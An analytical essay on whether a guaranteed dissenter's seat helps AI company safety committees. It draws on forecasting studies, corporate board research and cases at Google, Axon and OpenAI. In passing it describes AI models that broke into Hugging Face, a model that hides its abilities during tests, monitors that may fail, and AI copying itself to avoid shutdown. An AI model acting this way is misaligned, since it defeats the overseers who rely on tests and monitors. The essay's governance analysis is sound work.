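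Minority directors may do more by asking questions than by voting. *Enhancing Board Monitoring Tasks* finds that Italian boards with minority-elected directors are more engaged in monitoring, especially if institutional investors elected those directors. Companies with minority directors also paid higher dividends between 2005 and 2015, according to Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2019). The directors may have pressed for higher dividends because small shareholders often prefer them to leaving cash where a controlling shareholder can misuse it. Or investors may have proposed candidates mainly at companies that already had cash to pay out.

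Such a rule can also help someone win control of a board. In 2018 the activist fund Elliott, which owned 9% of Telecom Italia, proposed a long list of candidates. The list narrowly won the most votes, giving Elliott a majority of the board, according to ECGI's *Italian slate voting and semi-dispersed corporate ownership*.

### Expertise, a vote and someone to report to

Three features might explain why some of these seats seem to have achieved more than others: the member knows something relevant to the decision, her vote can change it, and she has somebody outside the body to report to.

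| Seat | Relevant expertise | A vote that mattered | Someone outside to report to | What researchers or participants observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public members of the RAC | Mostly not in biology | Yes, when officials refused split recommendations | Yes, through public meetings | Relaxed but mandatory rules; public trust |
| Outsiders on review boards | Usually little science | One vote among five or more | None by rule | Some felt heard, others did not |
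| German worker directors | Knowledge of the company | Shareholders can outvote them | The workforce | No detectable effect on wages |
| Finnish worker representatives | Knowledge of the company | Mostly no vote | The workforce | Higher productivity, fewer layoffs |
| Italian minority directors | Varies | Usually one or two votes among ten | The investors who proposed them | Rare open dissent; more monitoring |

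Having a vote explains the least about whether reserved seats work. German worker directors had votes and most Finnish representatives did not, yet the clearer benefits appeared in Finland. On the RAC, a losing vote mattered because an official above the committee might refuse to act on a divided recommendation, much as a lone judge's dissent may matter because a higher court can read it. A losing vote seems to matter much less when the majority can ignore it.

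Expertise fits the evidence somewhat better. The Finnish representatives knew things about the workplace that managers did not, and their companies became more productive. But German worker directors know their companies too. Expertise also can't explain why non-scientists felt heard at the NIH and ignored at academic health centres, unless the NIH chose or trained them better.

The Italian evidence most strongly supports giving directors someone outside the board to report to, since minority appointees were so prominent among the dissenters. But these appointees also owed their seats to different people than other directors did, and either difference could have made them bolder. Italian law gives every director another reason to speak up. A director who was not negligent can escape liability for a harmful decision by having her dissent promptly recorded in the minutes and informing the chair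 of the company's statutory auditors. Resigning does not give her the same protection.

These five cases are not a proper test, because three features that can each be present or absent make eight combinations. Researchers also measured different things in each case: wages in Germany, productivity in Finland, open dissent in Italy and members' feelings on review boards. Nobody measured how often any of these bodies reached the right decision with and without the reserved seat.

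Christiano has the expertise and a vote, but no right to report a disagreement to Delaware or California. Butcher, the scientist in a community seat, is the member most like him in these respects, but nobody has studied what difference Butcher made.

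## Do experts who disagree about AI risk change each other's minds?

AI experts seldom persuade one another about the long-term danger of AI. In two projects, worried and unworried people argued for weeks or months and hardly changed their views, although both sides thought they would learn something from tests for dangerous abilities. Experts also disagree so widely that a member who stands alone on a company's committee may hold a common opinion outside it. A rule that reserves a seat for a minority view therefore has to specify the group in which that view is a minority.

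### Who is in the minority?

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, company leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events over short periods). It also surveys the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that few researchers had tried to map the full range of opinion before.

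In spring 2026, the panel forecast how much AI will matter by 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts on average gave a 35% chance that it will matter about as much as electricity, 24% as much as agriculture and 11% as much as the rise of humans, which leaves 30% for something smaller. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that does nearly all desk work better than most professionals at a reasonable price. If the panel does agree, the median expert expects that to happen around 2050.

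Someone who gives that date is a moderate on the panel but might be the only sceptic among OpenAI's leaders, many of whom share Paul Christiano's concern about very rapid self-improvement. Conversely, a committee member who doubts that AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years is in the minority among experts but agrees with most of the public. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected a positive effect, but only 42% of the public did.

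The disagreement also depends on the harm in question. In 2022, superforecasters thought AI much less likely than experts did to cause human extinction. But in May and June 2026, LEAP asked about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put it at 70% and the median expert at 62%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

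A charter would therefore have to specify on which question and in which group the member is in the minority. The committee would also have to know what its members think. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who debate policy on such risks rarely state their starting beliefs. A committee that never writes down its members' estimates may be wrong about who is in the minority.

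Surveys can't settle the matter precisely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the usual problems: the wording of a question affects the answers, people who agree to take part may not be typical, and a number mentioned early on pulls estimates towards it. LEAP has also had trouble with wording. The institute corrected its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out that one question had asked people to predict the panel's later judgment rather than to estimate how likely an event was.

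### A tournament of persuasion

The institute had already tested whether experts and superforecasters could persuade each other. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasting dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to put both groups in teams, offer cash prizes and combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce estimates that both could accept.

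Experts and superforecasters did not converge in their forecasts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The gap was widest on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

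*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views, although the organisers had rewarded people for sharing their best arguments. An earlier report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), calls it puzzling that rational people exchanged millions of words without coming closer to agreement.

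The forecasters' failure to persuade each other is less puzzling if most of them could have already read the arguments they exchanged. Members of the hidden-profile groups had new facts to share, whereas the case for and against AI risk is public, and the forecasters mostly seem to have weighed the same material differently. They also had little to fear from being wrong, since nobody will check a forecast for 2100 in time to affect their reputations.

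The tournament's result is discouraging for a dissenter who hopes to change her colleagues' general opinion of AI. But on a committee, she may have seen a test result that the others haven't, and an argument over a new test result is closer to a hidden profile than to the tournament.

### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller and more intensive exercise, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*).

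The table gives the median answers. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| Question | Unworried group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that beats humans at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
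| Chance that AI does severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% had less to do with debate than it seems. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

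Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The median unworried participant spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well. But the groups may have been unusually far apart. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the worried participants. Nine of the 11 unworried participants were superforecasters.

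The two groups agreed that very capable AI was coming. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. The unworried group assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of large animals on most continents after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

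Commenting on the results, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the focus on extinction could mislead. He thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind. AI could take control from people but leave most of them alive, which the table's definition would not count as a catastrophe. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about whether AI would kill everyone, which a committee deciding on a release doesn't need to settle.

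The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The unworried group distrusted theory but said such a demonstration would shift their views. The worried group said they would become somewhat less worried if AI progressed for years without one.

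Even so, Jhrosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Their example of a fairly informative question involves a sceptic who starts at 1% and thinks a bad result has a 20% chance. Her estimate would more than triple after the bad result, to 3.4%, but remain far below 20%. Otherwise, it would fall to 0.4%.

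Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The researchers think people would mostly take such a change as a sign of important new information. On a committee, then, a dissenter might do better to convince the one colleague the others trust than to make the same case to everyone.

### Whose forecasts came true?

By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On four questions about AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For example, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

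Across all 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may expect faster progress in their own fields than other people do, which would explain why they were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

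Later forecasts have also underestimated AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a year and a half of predictions with events and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, followed by experts. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

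The worried side made the opposite, smaller mistake of expecting progress to be too fast. The AI Futures Project published a scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. He found company leaders only slightly too optimistic, so a committee that gave seats to people with good records of predicting AI progress might end up with more executives.

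None of this shows whose view of the long-term danger is right. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how much risk they saw by 2100. Fast progress also doesn't refute the unworried group's main reasons, since they expected very capable AI this century but doubted that it would kill everyone. It does count against their assumption that the world changes slowly, and it makes 2450 look very late. A dissenter who correctly predicted last year's benchmark results deserves some trust about next year's, but may still be wrong about whether the present safeguards work.

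### What changed minds in November 2026

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, members of the AI Futures Project wrote that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even the author with the earliest forecast gave only an even chance that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors expected AI to gain this ability in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

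The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, the group calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The group's most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported on 19 November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. One report appears to have done more to change experts' minds in a few weeks than the tournament's arguments did in four months. The revised forecasts may still be wrong, though, and METR's range for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.

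Most people change their views more slowly. LEAP asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters about AI's importance in 2040 twice, nine months apart. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer on a ten-level scale, although AI had improved a great deal in between. The forecasters who changed their views so much in November study AI progress full time and had built a model that the new number clearly contradicted. A part-time committee member is unlikely to have written down anything that a test result could contradict as clearly.

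The revision also shows a problem with view-based seats. If a company had reserved a charter seat in the summer for someone who expected automated AI research by the end of 2027, that person would have been an outlier even at the AI Futures Project. By mid-November she would have agreed with everybody there. A charter that reserves a seat for a specific opinion needs updating whenever the evidence changes, and the majority would probably control the update.

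### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Long-term risk is an extreme case, because nobody can check the answer. Experts also disagree about much smaller questions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge safety research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

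Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, when tossing coins would give 50%. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that researchers make independent mistakes. Two people who are each right with probability *a* then agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

and 53% agreement means that each is right about 62% of the time. The fifth member of a review committee might therefore disagree with a colleague almost half the time without holding a minority view at all.

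Discussion increased agreement only in some cases. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's revised preferences with those of the pair who had held a separate discussion. Agreement rose to 68% where the researcher felt strongly confident, but across all revised preferences it was 49%, no higher than before the discussions. Talking may have brought partners' views closer to each other's but not to anyone else's.

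The study's best-known figure, 77%, is the estimated agreement on 92 pairs of proposals, selected because a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. A stricter comparison gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. Either way, experienced researchers disagree with a confident colleague about a fifth of the time in cases that the colleague finds clear. A review body also has to decide the unclear cases, and those are probably the ones in which a dissenter speaks up.

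The study also recorded why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6%, both found the text confusing, and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A short conversation could correct most of these. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and ease.

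Only the first group is clearly noise in the sense used here. A difference in expectations may be the reason for having a dissenter, if somebody can test who is right. But research proposals differ from release decisions, ten people are a small sample, and some of them judged work outside their specialities. A committee could measure its own noise by having members write separate verdicts on a few old cases before discussing them.

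### Changing a test instead of an opinion

If debate rarely changes estimates, a dissenter may do better to ask for something her colleagues can accept without changing theirs. Suppose one member puts the chance that a model causes a disaster at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%. An extra test would cause a loss of 1 unit through delay and prevent half of such disasters. The first member should want the test if a disaster would cause a loss of more than 2,000 units, and the second if the loss would be more than 10. Shelving the model for good would prevent every such disaster but cause a loss of 1,000 units. The first member should agree to that only if the loss from a disaster would be more than 1,000,000 units, and the second only if it would be more than 5,000.

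If a disaster would mean a loss of 100,000 units, two experts whose risk estimates differ by a factor of 200 would both vote for the test, though only one would want to shelve the model.

In the adversarial collaboration, one unworried participant wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance. These were individual remarks, and the median estimate among unworried participants was much lower than 1%.

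*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had carried out such projects with their opponents, offers some further support. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their theories, but some learned under which conditions each side was right. A committee could use a finding like that, such as evidence that a monitor works on short tasks but fails on long ones.

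The closest real case is a 1988 gene-transfer trial, in which members who withheld their approval got more data from the researchers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has also asked for more data before its final reviews, but outsiders don't know whether a minority made the requests. No study has compared committees with and without a dissenter to see which order more tests, or whether the extra tests prevent mistakes. The evidence for using a dissenter's seat to request more tests consists of a few suggestive cases and people's predictions about what would change their own minds.

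Those predictions also date from 2023, when the worried group could expect to be reassured by a test that found nothing. But GPT-6 Astra can hide its abilities, so in the example of the five-member committee, such a result might satisfy the four members who favour release without changing the fifth member's mind. Before the test, they would all have to agree on how to tell whether Astra was performing at its full ability.

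## What has happened to dissenters on AI companies' boards and councils?

People who opposed an AI company's plans from a board or council have often resigned, lost their seats or seen the company go ahead anyway. But in three of the best-known cases, the dissenters were most of Axon's ethics board, most of OpenAI's directors in 2023 and everyone on OpenAI's well-being council. One more seat for a critic would probably have made no difference, because people outside these bodies could still ignore or reverse them.

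### Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The company picked eight outsiders to advise it on questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, but it was free to ignore their advice. Google wanted a range of viewpoints, and the members included computer scientists, a philosopher, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

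More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. They argued that AI systems already tended to fail the groups she had spoken against, so her opinions mattered to the council's work. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

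James therefore had no chance to object to anything Google planned, and nobody can say whether she would have improved its decisions. A seat for a minority view does little for safety decisions if the view is about something else, and her known disagreements with the employees concerned social policy. She had no record of disagreeing with AI researchers about how their systems behave. Her defenders could still argue that a council advising on Google's products needs at least one conservative, because people of every political opinion use them.

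Schuett and colleagues warn that a highly controversial appointee can damage an ethics board, which fits this case well. Google could have replaced James or kept her despite the protests, but it closed the council, which existed only because the company wanted it. A rule reserving her seat might have protected her from the other members, but not from Google's decision to close the council.

### Axon's ethics board

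Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for police forces, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 and chose its members. The board could only advise, but Axon sometimes followed its advice. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed to leave it out.

By 2022 the board had 12 members. After discussing for more than a year whether a few police forces should try out drones armed with Tasers, they voted 8 to 4 against the trial. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. This plan was much bigger than the trial the board had rejected, and members had pleaded with the company to hold back.

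Nine members resigned, but only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one person who had supported it also left, presumably over how Axon had treated the board. Axon paused the project just as the resignations became public.

The members' resignations may have achieved more than their vote did, although Smith was also facing heavy outside criticism. But by resigning, they gave up any say in what Axon did next. The company later replaced the board with a new advisory council.

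The four members in the minority on Axon's board were closer to the company's position, so a rule reserving a seat for the minority view on this question would have guaranteed a place for a supporter of the drones.

### The directors who removed Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had far more power than any adviser. In November 2023 the six members of its nonprofit board chose their own successors, answered to no shareholders and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. They were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

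Altman had welcomed Toner's appointment two years earlier. In OpenAI's (2021) announcement, Brockman praised her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI". The company therefore valued her partly for her concern about risk, as the OpenAI Foundation later valued Paul Christiano.

On 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chair. They said Altman had not been consistently candid with the board. As examples, Toner later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

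WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new directors, attributed the old board's dismissal of Altman to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety. It found that the board had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. The case is therefore weak evidence about how directors would fare if they tried to stop a dangerous model. It is better evidence about directors' access to information, since the four directors believed they could not rely on what the chief executive told them.

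More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Even Sutskever signed their letter. Many employees had a financial reason as well as loyalty to Altman, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and later joined the Safety and Security Committee. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, Silicon UK reported.

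The four directors had all the legal power they needed, but they could not run the company without its employees. Halting one release is a much smaller demand on employees than replacing the chief executive, so a safety committee's decisions should be easier to enforce. Employees could still resist a halt that came just before they expected to sell their shares.

### When a whole council objected

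OpenAI set up its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025 to advise it on how ChatGPT affects people's emotions and mental health. The company chose the members. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight, from fields such as psychology and psychiatry. OpenAI promised regular meetings in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) but added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

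On the day OpenAI introduced its wellbeing council, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, which surprised his staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that every council member objected when the company briefed them on this "adult mode" in January 2026. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors to get past the age checks. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

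There was evidence to support the worry about minors. At one point, OpenAI's age-estimation software misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would have given some 12 million of them access to adult mode. OpenAI replied that its software performed as well as others in the industry and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

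OpenAI postponed adult mode in early March and shelved it indefinitely later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the reversal to staff, investors and advisors. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* emphasises employees and investors, and mentions that the company had trouble training models that had previously avoided erotic content. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI wanted to wait for long-term research. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

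Even unanimous advice did not bind OpenAI, which kept working on the feature for about two months after the January briefing. The council may still have contributed to the reversal. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the council's opposition after the postponement but before the final decision, and employees or investors with doubts could then point to eight experts who shared them. But OpenAI also had technical problems and other products to finish, so it might have dropped the feature anyway.

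The council had a clearer influence on features that OpenAI already wanted. Before formally creating the council, OpenAI consulted several future members about parental controls, and their comments changed the tone of its messages to parents and teenagers. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes work with the council on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Outside experts may find it easier to improve a planned product than to stop it.

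By June 2026, OpenAI's web page about the council listed only six members. Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford were missing, and the page did not explain why. All eight members had reportedly opposed adult mode, so opposition alone cannot explain why only these two were missing.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Members of a review body also depend on employees who have no seat on it. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three such employees. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were safety researchers, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. They could investigate problems and raise concerns, but had no vote on any release. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that OpenAI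 had asked to examine the incident.

OpenAI said it fired the three because they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

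OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

The three replied on 8 October in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information to the press about model designs that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that the leak had undermined their own work, including an effort to get companies to agree on limits to such designs.

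Each of them heard a different explanation. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. According to the letter, he had tried to follow OpenAI's policies for the investigation as they stood, but the company was still writing them while the investigation was under way. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. The letter says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives.

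Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She had access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and asked IT to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. The executive's messages appeared among her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes, according to the letter.

Both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni talked to outsiders and that Wang opened the email, but they disagree about whether this broke the rules. OpenAI also claims there were other violations, which it has not described in public. It may have good reasons for withholding them, such as protecting the same confidential information or avoiding a lawsuit. But the former employees can't answer accusations that nobody has put to them, and Korbak received nothing in writing.

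Some evidence suggests that OpenAI does not fire people just for wanting more caution. A petition using the term "pacing", which Wang had coined for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, attracted 394 signatures from OpenAI employees, and the company evidently did not dismiss most of them. Still, signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is safer than spending months showing outside investigators what went wrong. The three may also have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced more leniently against less troublesome employees.

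OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers before for allegedly leaking confidential information. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo) named Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on it. Aschenbrenner later said that the company had objected to his sending board members a memo warning that its security was weak. OpenAI denied dismissing him for raising concerns.

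### Why a dissenter needs employees who will talk

The fifth member in the GPT-6 Astra example doubts the monitors, but she works part-time and hasn't tested the model herself. Korbak had been trying to find out why models like Astra had become harder to monitor, so she would want to question an employee like him. If whoever takes over his work is afraid to answer frankly, the fifth member may hear only what was in the official briefing.

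Suppose five engineers know about a fault in the monitors, and each has a 40% chance of mentioning it to the dissenting member. She then has a 92% chance of hearing about it. If fear lowers each engineer's chance to 10%, hers falls to 41%. If only one engineer knows, her chance falls from 40% to 10%. She still has her vote, but she is much less likely to have evidence that would persuade anyone else. The four members who favour release lose less, because they can make their case from the briefing.

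Nobody has measured how many OpenAI employees now keep quiet. Korbak and colleagues, who no longer worked there and had a stake in the answer, wrote that the dismissals had frightened the people they used to work with. Two years earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Fortune (2024) of a similar "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research about AI's risks.

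Outside investigators could give the fifth member another source of information. Christiano may be well placed to use them, since METR grew out of an organisation he founded. But investigators need employees who can find the right records and explain them, which had been Korbak's job. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to reduce METR's access. OpenAI responded that it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

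### Too little power, or the wrong people?

| Case | Who chose the dissenters | What they could do | How many dissented | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council, 2019 | Google | Advise | None, because it never met | Google dissolved it |
| Axon's ethics board, 2022 | Axon | Advise | 8 of 12 | Axon announced a larger plan, nine members resigned and the company paused the plan |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | The board itself | Dismiss the chief executive | 4 of 6 | Altman returned, and three of the four left the board |
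| OpenAI's well-being council, 2026 | OpenAI | Advise | 8 of 8 | OpenAI continued work on adult mode, then shelved it |
| OpenAI's safety employees, 2026 | OpenAI's managers | Investigate and raise concerns | They had no seats | OpenAI dismissed them |

A lack of power explains what happened at Axon and on the well-being council. Both groups knew the subject, reached a clear view and told the company before it acted. It is hard to see what better-chosen members would have done differently. The Axon members who resigned might have kept some influence by staying, as three others did, but they had just watched the chief executive disregard a vote they had spent a year preparing for.

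The OpenAI directors had the power to remove Altman, but they explained their decision badly. They gave employees only a brief, vague reason, and Microsoft learned of the decision just before the public did. Sutskever later testified that the process had been rushed and that the board was inexperienced. Toner has said that the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to work against them if he found out. That is a fair defence of their secrecy before the vote, but not of how little they said afterwards, when hundreds of employees were deciding whom to support.

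The directors might have lost even with a better explanation, given the money at stake and Altman's popularity. But their mistakes lost them control of the board, whereas an adviser who explains an objection poorly may lose only the argument. A company that gives a dissenter the power to halt a release therefore has more reason to choose someone who can explain the decision to the people it affects.

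Google's council never met, so the trouble came from the company's choice of member and not from James's conduct on the council. The dismissals of October 2026 could support either explanation. If OpenAI's account is accurate, three people who cared about safety were careless with information entrusted to them. If their own account is accurate, they did what their jobs required and had no protection when the company changed its mind about the rules.

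None of these bodies had a guaranteed seat for a dissenter, and none of the disputes depended on whether one member could persuade a majority of colleagues, so these cases can't show whether such a seat improves decisions. They are better evidence that a company can overrule, dissolve or wait out a whole body, in which case it matters little who sits on it.

### Disputes that leave no record

These cases are also the ones that outsiders heard about, and a dispute is more likely to become public if it ends badly. Suppose dissenters at one company object to 100 plans and quietly win 60 of the arguments, while 5 of the 40 defeats end in public resignations. At another company, dissenters win only 10 of 100 arguments, and again 5 defeats become public. Outsiders would see five failures and no successes at each company, although dissenters at the first win six times as often.

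Some successes do become public. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee twice formally requested a delay, which is known only because its chair had to testify in a lawsuit. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra may have been another success for a dissenter, but CBS News didn't identify anyone who argued against release.

Many failures also stay hidden. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time". The public learned how serious the disagreement was only when he left.

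Other people left without explaining why. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, under the terms of their exit agreements. After the press revealed those terms, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never taken anyone's shares. But the agreements may have kept some earlier disputes secret, so nobody can safely assume that most unrecorded cases were successes.

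## Which powers and procedures make a dissenting seat useful?

A company that reserves a seat for a dissenter still has to decide who chooses her, what information she can see and what happens when she objects. Nuclear and food regulators have worked for years on how to handle objections, and AI companies could copy parts of their procedures. Nobody has tested any of these rules on an AI company's committee, so the evidence for each comes from other settings.

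### Choosing the member and keeping her

The majority should not have sole control over who fills the dissenting seat. Among directors leaving Italian boards, those who openly dissented were far more likely than the others to have been chosen by minority shareholders. An outside body, such as a professional society or a government testing institute, could nominate three candidates, and the company's board could pick one. The outside body may know little about the company or favour people who attract publicity, which is a reason to leave the final choice to the board.

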